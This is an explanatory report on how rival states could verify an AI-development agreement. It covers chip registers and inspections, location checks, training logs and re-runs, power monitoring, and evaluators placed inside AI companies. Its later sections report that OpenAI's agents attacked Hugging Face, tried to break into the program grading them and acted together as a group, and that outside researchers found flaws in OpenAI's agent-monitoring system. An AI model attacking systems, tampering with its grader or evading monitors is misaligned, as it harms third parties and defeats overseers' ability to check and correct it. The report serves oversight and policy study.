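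Inspectors would spot-check serial numbers in data centres, much as New START's inspectors spot-checked missiles. MIRI thinks these inspections could begin almost immediately with current technology. Inspectors would need access to the hall but not to the models or data, so a visit would expose less than examining the computing work would. They would still see how the host arranges and connects its machines, which a company may consider a trade secret.

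Staffing would be the first practical limit. According to *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*, a member of Congress said at a February 2026 hearing that the US export-control agency had only 11 officers checking goods abroad. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) calls on-site inspections effective but expensive and suggests saving them for high-risk cases. The government could also accredit private auditors, though no accreditation system exists yet.

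Between visits, cameras could watch the doors and loading areas, and seals could show whether anyone had opened a cabinet. Both are familiar in nuclear plants, but a data centre is busier than a store of spent fuel. Technicians replace failed parts all the time, so they would often break seals on individual cabinets for innocent reasons. Seals on spare chips in storage would be more practical. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper-proof enclosures for servers among the equipment that someone still has to design and manufacture. Video calls in which an auditor directs the camera cost less than visits, but Avellar considers them easier to manipulate.

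### Chips that report where they are

A chip can also help prove its location. A trusted server at a known place sends it a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur that quickly cannot be in Beijing, which is over 4,000 km away. Congested networks make the chip seem further away than it is, so it takes several servers to narrow the area.

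IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that software-only location verification would cost less than $1 million, and recommends combining it with a central register. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five kinds of location check. Only physical inspections and delay measurements met all four of their criteria, which were verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay measurements in any of them.

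That comparison was about catching smugglers. Under an agreement between rivals, the government hosting the chips might want to deceive whoever is checking, and MIRI says the security in current chips isn't designed to withstand an attacker with a state's resources. Inspections could then be worth their higher cost. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by the peculiarities of its hardware instead of a secret key stored on it. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

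Nvidia already sells something close to this. Its Fleet Intelligence software, generally available since May 2026, sends data about each machine to a service Nvidia runs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it would require specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the software, but gave no start date and did not explain how auditors would verify locations. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the system covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery. The Chinese government is unlikely to accept an American company's software as a neutral source, so an agreement would need a version that both sides could examine.

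A law may soon make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to put the act in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century but had not yet voted on the final version.

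The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The department can choose delay measurements, periodic audits or another method. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that periodic audits would not have to be random or at short notice. The criticism is fair, but the department could address it when it writes the rules.

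An industry group that includes Nvidia called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. A former congressman raises a more serious objection in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He recalls that strict American rules on satellites in 1998 encouraged foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts. If chip buyers reacted the same way, a tracking law would leave more of the world's computing power outside any American register.

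The act covers only exports, so it also would not help China count the chips inside the United States under the example agreement.

| Check | Maturity in December 2026 | Cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Ordinary software, but no register between rival states | Probably modest; mostly record-keeping | Maps a country's computing power |
| Serial-number inspection | Could begin almost immediately (MIRI) | High, because of staff and travel | Foreigners enter the data hall |
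| Seals and cameras | Proven in nuclear plants; server enclosures still need development | Moderate equipment cost, plus people to review footage | Repairs cause many false alarms |
| Location reporting | In early commercial use | Under $1 million for the software approach (IAPS) | Current chips may not resist tampering by a state |

Avellar suggests running delay measurements all the time and doing a video or physical inspection when something looks odd. Delay measurements work only once a chip is installed and connected, so the register would have to cover chips in transit or in a warehouse.

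### What a sample can prove

Inspectors cannot read every serial number in a country with a million advanced chips, but they do not need to. Suppose that 1% of the entries in the register are false, perhaps because the chips are not where the register places them. Each randomly chosen entry has a 99% chance of being true. The chance that 300 random checks find at least one false entry is

> 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

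so inspectors would detect the problem about 95% of the time. As long as the register is much larger than the sample, its size hardly matters. The share of false entries matters a great deal:

| False entries | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.3% | 59% | About 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |

A given percentage represents more chips in a larger register. In a register of one million chips, 1% is 10,000 chips, which would take over nine months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. If the register grew to ten million chips, 0.3% would be 30,000 chips, enough to finish the run in 14 weeks. Inspectors would then need about 1,000 checks to have the same chance of noticing.

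The calculation assumes that inspectors pick chips at random from the whole register, which would require visiting many sites. If they visited only five of a hundred equally sized sites, and all the false entries were at one of the hundred, they would have a 5% chance of visiting that site, however many racks they opened at each one. A false entry may also be a clerical mistake. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, 300 checks should turn up about three errors, so inspectors would have to find out whether the missing chips were in a nearby rack or had been moved to another country.

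Even a perfect sample of declared sites can only test whether the register describes those sites correctly. It cannot reveal a site that the state left out. To check whether the register is complete, inspectors have to compare it with sources that the declaring state did not produce, such as manufacturers' sales records, customs data or satellite images.

Suppose officials estimate from supply records that a country has one million advanced chips, give or take 5%, and its register lists 960,000. The missing 40,000 are within the margin of error, so officials could not reasonably accuse anyone of hiding them. But that many chips are enough for the example run, so a 5% margin is too wide here, though it would be excellent in most economic statistics.

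Information from people may be the best way to narrow the search for secret computing sites. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement and put more weight on intelligence work, interviews with staff and protected whistleblowers. A large secret site needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might talk. How well this works depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are, and an outsider cannot measure either.

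### Chips that are hard to count

Chips sold before any register existed are the hardest to account for, because their owners would have to declare them and some will have passed through several resellers. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can cryptographically confirm the identity and configuration of the company's two newest generations of chips, but not of the older generation that includes the H100. If a first inventory missed 200,000 H100s, they would become a smaller share of the world's stock as it grew. Until they wore out, however, anyone who brought them together could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks, and better algorithms would let their owner do more with them over time.

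Smuggling makes the opening inventory much less certain. A Plebe's Site's *Chip Smuggling* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, potentially a third of the country's computing power. The difference between the low and high figures is more than 40 times the size of the 30,000-chip cluster in the example. Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 alone. These figures come from statistical models built on the schemes that investigators have found, so they depend on a guess about how many schemes remain hidden.

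China's government may not know how many smuggled chips are in the country, because the buyers had good reason to keep quiet. Declaring the chips would also give the US government evidence of export control violations. An agreement could promise not to punish owners who declared previously smuggled chips by a certain date. Without such a promise, the first inventory would probably omit many of the chips that American officials most want to find. However, Congress would be reluctant to forgive the smuggling.

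Rented computing causes a different kind of uncertainty, because officials may know where chips are without knowing who is using them. A Chinese company can train a model on chips in Malaysia, all of which may be correctly registered there. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. American officials should learn more from the licence applications about who rents what. Under the example agreement, both the country hosting the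 chips and the home country of the company training the model could declare the training run, and officials could look for runs that only one country had declared. This would require countries such as Malaysia to cooperate.

Chips made in China never pass through the American supply chain. Townhall reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) judge in *The Lithography Loophole* that China's machines will almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end logic dies (the pieces of silicon inside such chips) during 2026. Printing capacity is a poor guide to how many working chips factories deliver, and a Huawei chip may not match the speed of an Nvidia one. Estimates of China's computing power therefore have to allow for errors in both the number of chips and their speed. Only factory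 records could reduce this uncertainty much, and inspectors would have to check them at the factory.

Outside observation still gives some idea of the scale. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But as China makes more of its own computing power, inspectors have to rely more on pictures of buildings and less on sales records.

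Satellite pictures would also become less useful if developers learned to link distant data centres efficiently, because the largest single building would no longer indicate the largest possible training run. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor relatively small data centres, and give 5,000 chips as an example of a size that could matter. At Omaha's ratio, 5,000 H100-class chips would use about 6 MW, far below what satellite analysts look for. An agreement that covered such sites would need many more inspectors, who could find them only through the register or from people who knew about them.

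## Checking what the computers were used for

Once inspectors have counted the chips, a state under the example agreement would still have to show that a declared training run was what the company claimed, and that the same chips had not been used for another large run. It would have to do this without revealing the company's code, data or weights to its rival.

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, an article by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, gives examples of claims that outsiders could check at a data centre. One is that the chips are only running finished models, not training new ones. Another is that a training run uses the agreed code and data.

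Baker and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts and concluded that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification for work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Three layers rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence services. The other three rely on hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power.

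Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a state that defeated one would still face the others. If each of the three hardware layers had a 60% chance of detecting a secret run, and they failed independently, at least one would detect it about 94% of the time. The combined chance would be lower if the layers shared a weakness. The two that use separate devices might share one, because both depend on trusted computers to analyse the recordings.

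### Tamper-evident logs

Nearly all the methods need a reliable log of what happened during training. The company's software first computes a *hash* of the starting weights, the code and the training data. A hash is a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Changing one number in a file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. At regular intervals, the software saves a snapshot of the model and adds its hash to the log, together with the hash of the previous entry. Changing any entry later would alter every entry after it. If the company sends the newest hash to the other government each day, it cannot rewrite the log without that government noticing.

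The other government learns how many entries there are and roughly when the company made them, but nothing about the model. It also does not yet know whether the entries were true when the company wrote them.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tested a more detailed version on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Their software takes a fingerprint at every update of the weights and occasionally repeats an update to check it. On the largest model, training used at most 11% more memory and took at most 19% longer, which would add up to five and a half days to a 29-day run. A log with fewer entries should add much less. Liu and Sharma designed the system to help scientists trust one another's results. They assume that whoever trains the model cannot break into the software that writes the log, which is reasonable for a university laboratory but not for a government.

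*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a simpler prototype that produces a signed record of a finished model so that anyone can check whether its files have changed. So far it handles only small jobs with images or tables of data.

### Re-running randomly chosen segments

To find out whether a log is true, checkers can repeat some of the training. Suppose the company divides its run of 10^26 FLOP into 10,000 equal segments of 10^22 FLOP each. On 100,000 chips, a segment takes about four minutes. The company saves a snapshot after each one, and the check then works like this:

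1. The company sends the other government the hashes of its snapshots, code and data.
2. Officials choose 300 segments at random.
3. For each chosen segment, the company brings the starting snapshot, the code and the data to a facility that both sides trust.
4. Computers there confirm that the files match the hashes, then repeat the training in that segment.
5. They compare the result with the company's next snapshot.
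6. The facility reports only whether the two match.

The 300 segments make up 3% of the run's computation. At $2 per chip-hour, repeating them would cost about $4.2 million, compared with $139 million for the run itself. A facility with 3,000 chips would need 29 days, so it could keep pace with the run if officials chose about 75 segments a week. Checking during the run would also reveal problems before the model was finished and allow the company to delete the snapshots that officials had not chosen. Keeping all 10,000 snapshots would require 100,000 terabytes if each took up 10 terabytes.

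If 100 of the 10,000 segments were false, the sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only one were false, the chance would be 3%. Re-running segments is therefore a good way to establish that a log as a whole describes a real run, but it could easily miss a brief departure from the declared work. Baker and colleagues suggest adding tests of the whole record that take little computation. For example, a model tends to perform better on the data it was trained on most recently, so computers can test a snapshot of the model on the data that the company says it used last. Baker and colleagues do not establish which combination of tests would be enough against a determined state.

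According to *OVIG* (2026), repeating a segment of training requires the company to record the order of the data, the rule for updating the weights, the random numbers and the numerical settings, in addition to the weights and data themselves. Later rounds of training are harder to repeat because the model often learns from its own attempts, sometimes while using outside tools. The company would also have to save those attempts and the tools' outputs.

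The trusted facility is the hardest part to arrange. In the design by Baker and colleagues, the inspecting government supplies and guards the computers, while the host government, which is under inspection, controls the room around them and everything that leaves it. Tests programmed in advance would reveal the least, but they might not handle something unexpected. Human auditors could investigate oddities, but they would remember what they saw. An AI agent might do the same work, and the host could erase its memory afterwards, though both governments would have to trust the same agent.

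### When honest machines disagree

The two results may not match exactly even if nobody cheated, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them affects the rounding. For example, if a machine that keeps only three digits adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds it up to 101. An AI chip does thousands of additions at once and may finish them in a different order each time. Every update starts from the result of the previous one, so small differences can build up during a segment.

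*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) makes two comparisons. The hashes of the recorded files must match exactly. The recomputed numbers only have to fall within a tolerance, because the smallest difference in the weights would completely change their hash. The tolerance depends on how precisely the chips store numbers.

If the tolerance is too strict, honest companies will fail the check. If each honestly reported segment had a 1% chance of falling outside the tolerance, about three of the 300 segments would fail, and 95% of honest runs would have at least one failure. Reducing that to 3% of honest runs would require a chance of about one in 10,000 per segment. A looser tolerance would achieve this, but it would also make a real difference between the declared and actual training harder to detect.

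Companies can reduce the variation between repeated runs by fixing the order of the calculations and recording the random numbers. Baker and colleagues note that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, which suggests that exact repetition is possible even for frontier models. Fixing the order may slow the computation, because Nvidia-style chips work faster when they can vary it. Checkers could instead measure how much honest runs differ and look for results outside that range. In some experiments that the study cites, the variation between honest runs was small compared with the effect of a false declaration.

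Checkers would match the company's results most closely by using the same kind of chip, but American officials may not trust a Huawei chip, and Chinese officials may not trust one from Nvidia. Converting the code to run on a different chip would probably make the results differ more. Simulating the original chip in software would avoid this, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that it costs around 10,000 times as much as using the chip.

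### Attestation by the chip

With attestation, the AI chip itself produces the evidence. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts up, a feature called *secure boot* checks that its basic software is an approved version. That software records hashes of the program, the model and the data, and the chip signs the record with its key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the record came from that chip and that nobody has altered it.

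In this way, a checker might learn that one program had trained one model on 2,000 chips for nine days, without seeing the program or the model. A related feature called *Confidential Computing* lets two parties combine their secrets for one agreed purpose. For example, a government could run a secret test on a rival's secret model, and each side would learn only the agreed result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this for safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

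Baker and colleagues think attestation would give the clearest view of what a chip has done, but they expect that attackers could break current versions. Researchers with small budgets have defeated security features made by leading companies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this type. A government has far greater resources and may also have influence over the company that designs or makes the chips. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw once they have sold the chip. Replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

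### Separate recording devices

Verification devices separate from the AI chips avoid some of these problems. Both governments can examine a simple device more easily than a complicated chip, and technicians can add some of them to existing data centres.

A *network tap* records the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes capturing all traffic in and out of a data centre and storing a timestamped hash of it. If officials later ask about a particular period, the company has to show that its declared work matches the recorded traffic. Until then, the other government has only the hashes and times. These taps cover only the data centre's outside links, so checkers need other evidence about what happens inside.

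Taps between the machines inside a cluster would reveal more, but they would have to handle an enormous amount of data. At 100 gigabytes a second, traffic on one link would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap would have to record random samples or analyse the data immediately. Individual chips exchange data even faster, and tapping those connections would mean redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the computer. Baker and colleagues also say that working out exactly what program a cluster ran from such recordings is an unsolved problem.

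Power meters are simpler. They can show how long the chips were working, and checkers can use the formula for training computation to compare that with the time the declared work should have taken. Suppose meters show that 100,000 chips worked for 40 days, or 96 million chip-hours, and the company declares a training run of 10^26 FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, the run would have used about 69 million chip-hours, and the company would have to account for the other 27 million. At 30%, it would have used almost 93 million, leaving just over 3 million unexplained. Meter readings alone can't show which is true, because the share of peak can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming that the company is efficient and offering technical help to companies that are not. That offer would be awkward between two countries racing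 each other, which Baker and colleagues partly acknowledge by proposing financial compensation.

A narrow margin of error might require a separate device for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One device per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Any of these devices could contain hidden spying equipment, so the study recommends that both governments approve the same simple design and take apart a random sample of the devices.

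Scher and Thiergart, the MIRI researchers, are especially interested in a more elaborate device called a Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG. This is a secure processor, placed next to an AI chip, that can save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. They also propose restricting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text to users but too slow for the group to contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors could check the connections without seeing any code. The example agreement does not require such a restriction, but at sites that only serve customers, a company might accept it in return for fewer inspections.

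### Telling training from other work

Power use can also indicate what kind of work a chip is doing. Training repeatedly updates the model's weights, unlike running a finished model, and these updates affect how much current the chip draws.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of work with a small model. Kimpson trained the detection software only on recordings of permitted work, so it would flag anything that looked different. It detected all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

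At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Checkers could probably ignore most of them, because a large training run would affect thousands of chips at once. But an experiment with one chip cannot show how well this would work.

The method also needs complete and honest recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor raised an alarm almost continuously while the chip was idle, so the mistake was obvious. Other faults caused the monitor to raise no alarm during training. Checkers can discover some of these faults by testing the monitor on work they know to be training.

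Kimpson also summarises two earlier studies from 2026 that trained software on labelled examples. Gargiulo and Kulp used a chip's current to identify training with 97% accuracy, even for model families absent from the examples. Rahman and Tajdari achieved 98% accuracy across nine types of chip, using the chips' built-in measurements. Both methods did worse against some unfamiliar attempts to hide training, and in the worst case Rahman and Tajdari's method detected only 43% of it. Gargiulo and Kulp added another test that raised detection back to at least 98% in their own difficult case.

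Even a perfect classifier would not measure the size of a run or distinguish a declared run from an undeclared one. Baker and colleagues add that the distinction between training and running models may become less useful, because developers increasingly run finished models to generate training data for new ones. Classification is most useful at a site whose owner says no training happens there.

### Cryptographic proofs

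A *zero-knowledge proof* would protect secrets best. The company's computers express a calculation as a very large set of equations and produce a short proof that all of them hold. The other government can check the proof quickly without a trusted facility, and it learns only that a specific claim is true, such as that a model with a certain hash was trained with 10^26 FLOP on data with another hash.

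The drawback is that the proof takes a long time to produce. Liu and Sharma cite a method that takes up to a second for each update of a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, one update of a model with a trillion parameters, which is 100,000 times larger, could take as long as 28 hours, and training involves many thousands of updates. Using more computers would shorten the wait without reducing the total computation.

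*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the researcher Yonadav Shavit rejected these proofs as too inefficient for large training runs. Shavit proposed using a neutral, jointly trusted cluster instead. Proofs may be practical sooner for small calculations, such as showing that the entries in a company's log add up to a total within the declared band without revealing the size of each entry.

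### What governments could use now

| Method | What the checker learns | What stays hidden | Added cost | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | Number and order of entries | Weights, data and code | Up to 19% more time in a detailed test | Prototypes on small models |
| Re-running segments | Whether sampled segments match | Everything else, if the facility is secure | 3% of the computation in the example, plus the facility | No facility that rivals both trust |
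| Attestation | Hashes of the program, model and data | Their contents | Possibly new chips | On sale, but probably not secure against a state |
| Network taps | Traffic hashes and times, or samples | Contents, if the tap stores only hashes | Devices on many links | Pilots |
| Power sensors | Working time and likely type of work | Weights, data and code | From one device per rack to one per chip | Small experiments |
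| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whether one statement is true | Everything else | Far too much computation for a frontier run | Small models only |

Harack and colleagues (Oxford) and Scher and Thiergart (MIRI) agree that rival states could not rely on most of these methods today. The Oxford forecast of success after five years depends on both new devices in existing data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, that can run private calculations. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and estimate that most methods need years of research. Physical inspections are an exception, but they mainly help to count and locate chips.

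The two reports differ more about what to do in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart think greater access can often make up for missing technology. For example, checkers could classify a chip's work more reliably if they could temporarily look at the code. Harack and colleagues assume that a treaty may have to cover secret military and intelligence work, where governments would be much less likely to allow this. So an agreement about commercial data centres could probably begin earlier than the Oxford forecast implies. If the same sites were also used for military work, the two governments might have to wait for the technology.

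Baker and colleagues describe the remaining work mostly as a list of unsolved problems. Researchers have to design the taps and sensors, build small trusted clusters and predict how much power a given training run should use. Outside experts must then try to break the results. In early 2025, most of these problems were receiving little or no attention. One funder had granted $4.1 million for FlexHEG research in 2024, and another announced an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for related hardware. Even at the higher figure, the total is about a tenth of the computing cost of the training run in the example.

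In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version of a FlexHEG in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. The work Amodo describes is still at the pilot stage. The firm is building a system for re-running AI work, with network taps on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, operates a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. This is the developers' own account and does not yet include any results.

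A cautious first agreement could require companies to keep logs before anyone can check them fully. Companies would get used to keeping them, and inspectors could examine old runs once a trusted facility opened. But the two governments would be storing more and more sensitive records.

### Separating compliance from other secrets

War on the Rocks uses the term *filterability* for its requirement that checks reveal only whether a state is complying. The inspected state should be able to check for itself what the system collected, kept and passed on, so a promise by inspectors to ignore other information would not be enough.

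Re-running comes fairly close to this standard. The facility can return 300 answers of "match" or "no match", and the host can make sure nothing else leaves. A log is more revealing if it includes the exact time of all 10,000 segments, because a rival could see every interruption and speed improvement. The company could keep those times private and release only hashes and totals.

Power recordings are the hardest to filter, because the same signal contains both the evidence of training and the other information. Kimpson notes that researchers have already used power signatures to identify particular workloads on supercomputers. Officials who collect a recording to check whether a chip was training might therefore later use it to find out what the chip was training.

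That illustrates the main objection in War on the Rocks, that better analysis of the same data reveals more violations but also more about the country being monitored. Records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computers are. Officials could combine even a very limited report with satellite pictures, hiring and scientific publications to estimate when a new model would be ready. The article argues that these problems make one another worse, because governments that fear exposure will restrict the data, which leaves more doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more inspection.

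One response is to analyse the data on site, release only the answer and delete the recordings soon afterwards. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies might keep some sensitive data for only a few days. They also point out that checkers could re-examine stored programs when their methods improve, which might deter a state that expects to defeat today's checks. Keeping records longer strengthens this deterrent but gives a rival more time to learn from any it holds.

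The two governments could reduce the conflict by keeping full records in the country where the training happened and exchanging only the hashes. Inspectors could ask to examine an old run at the trusted facility, and until then the other government would have almost nothing to analyse. The host could still destroy the records, but the other government would have the hashes as evidence that the records had existed and could ask why they were missing.

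## Placing evaluators inside AI companies

Evaluators have to test the finished model, read the company's internal documents and talk to its staff to learn whether the model would help someone make a weapon and whether the company followed its own safety rules. Even a complete and accurate record of the training run cannot show either. Power meters and hashes also cannot confirm Company A's answers about dangerous abilities on the sample declaration form.

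### What each kind of access can show

| Form of access | What an outsider can do | Claim it can support | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test through an interface | Put questions to the model, as a customer would | The model gave these answers under these conditions | Whether it behaves the same way elsewhere |
| Test with deeper access | Try versions without safeguards, read the model's reasoning, compare stages of training | The model has, or probably lacks, a particular dangerous ability | Abilities that nobody tested |
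| Audit of safety practice | Compare internal records with the company's promises | The company did what its policy requires | Whether the policy is good enough |
| Embedded evaluator | Follow the work for months with employee-like access | Daily practice matches the records | Anything outside the agreed access |
| Staff interview | Ask how people made a decision | Those responsible give consistent accounts | What they do not know or are afraid to mention |
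| Protected whistleblowing | Receive a warning from an employee | Someone with direct knowledge disputes the company's account | How common the problem is; silence proves little |

Governments already run tests with deeper access. According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, on a weekly schedule and with tools unavailable to the public. A foreign government, though a close US ally, was therefore examining an American company's safeguards.

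Audits depend heavily on how much the auditor can read. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic assesses the risks of its own models. For the first, in 2025, METR's staff read the unredacted report and an internal critique of it, and questioned Anthropic employees in writing and in person. In a review of a later report, METR (2026) judged that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions were too coarse.

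The next report shows what evaluators gain from private access. The public version, released in August 2026, said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a possibility that readers of the public version had little reason to suspect.

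An auditor also needs to know which promise to check. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions by the time it had a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had reached the third level without defining the fourth in the detail it had promised. Anthropic answered that an October 2024 revision had replaced the original commitment, and that its current policy defines the abilities that would trigger the fourth level. An international agreement could avoid such disputes by having each company file a dated copy of its policy and give notice of any change.

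AVERI, an auditing institute founded in January 2026 under the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has tried to standardise how much confidence an audit can give. Its framework defines four AI Assurance Levels, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Two governments could use a scale like this to specify how thoroughly to check each declaration.

### Staff who talk to outsiders

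Interviews help outsiders find the records that matter and learn how people interpreted a vague rule. They work badly if the company picks the interviewees or listens in. METR proposed in October 2026 that developers allow private interviews, and its staff held about fifteen in their most recent study of Anthropic.

That same month, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, says two of them attributed their firing to how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed the researchers' account and said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were "afraid to speak". Whichever side is right, evaluators will learn less from employees who think they could be fired over an interview.

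Legal protection for employees who report dangers is narrow. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing employees who work on serious safety risks for reporting a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law does not list outside evaluators as recipients of protected reports, and it may not protect engineers who are not responsible for safety.

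Reporting to a rival government would be even more dangerous. An American who gave a laboratory's secrets to Chinese officials would risk prosecution for espionage, as would a Chinese engineer who gave them to American officials. An agreement would therefore have to let employees report to an authority in their own country, and require that authority to tell the other government that it had received a serious warning. This safeguard would be weak if the employee's own government had approved the violation.

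### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, investigated the attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often missing details, wrong or overconfident.

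The investigation still revealed behavior that no count of chips or record of computation could have shown. Amodei cites it for his description of agents that sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to break into the program that graded them. But a six-day investigation of one attack could not establish how often OpenAI's agents misbehaved. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is an allegation, but a court can order a company to hand over documents, which invited researchers cannot do.

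METR and Redwood also tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. One researcher from each organization worked at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Staff accompanied them on site, and they used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several new weaknesses. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that OpenAI reported fixing every weakness that affected its live safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

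Using escorts and keeping devices on site is much like managed access at a chemical factory, so rival states could probably adapt both practices. The publication terms would be a poor model, because a government has little reason to rely on a report if it cannot tell whether the report is complete.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have carried out

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators to check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

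Anthropic was the first to start, announcing on 15 October that a METR team had begun work under the new terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without permission, and those in the third also have employee-like access. METR is in the third tier, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first. Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, so Anthropic seems to have conceded some of that control.

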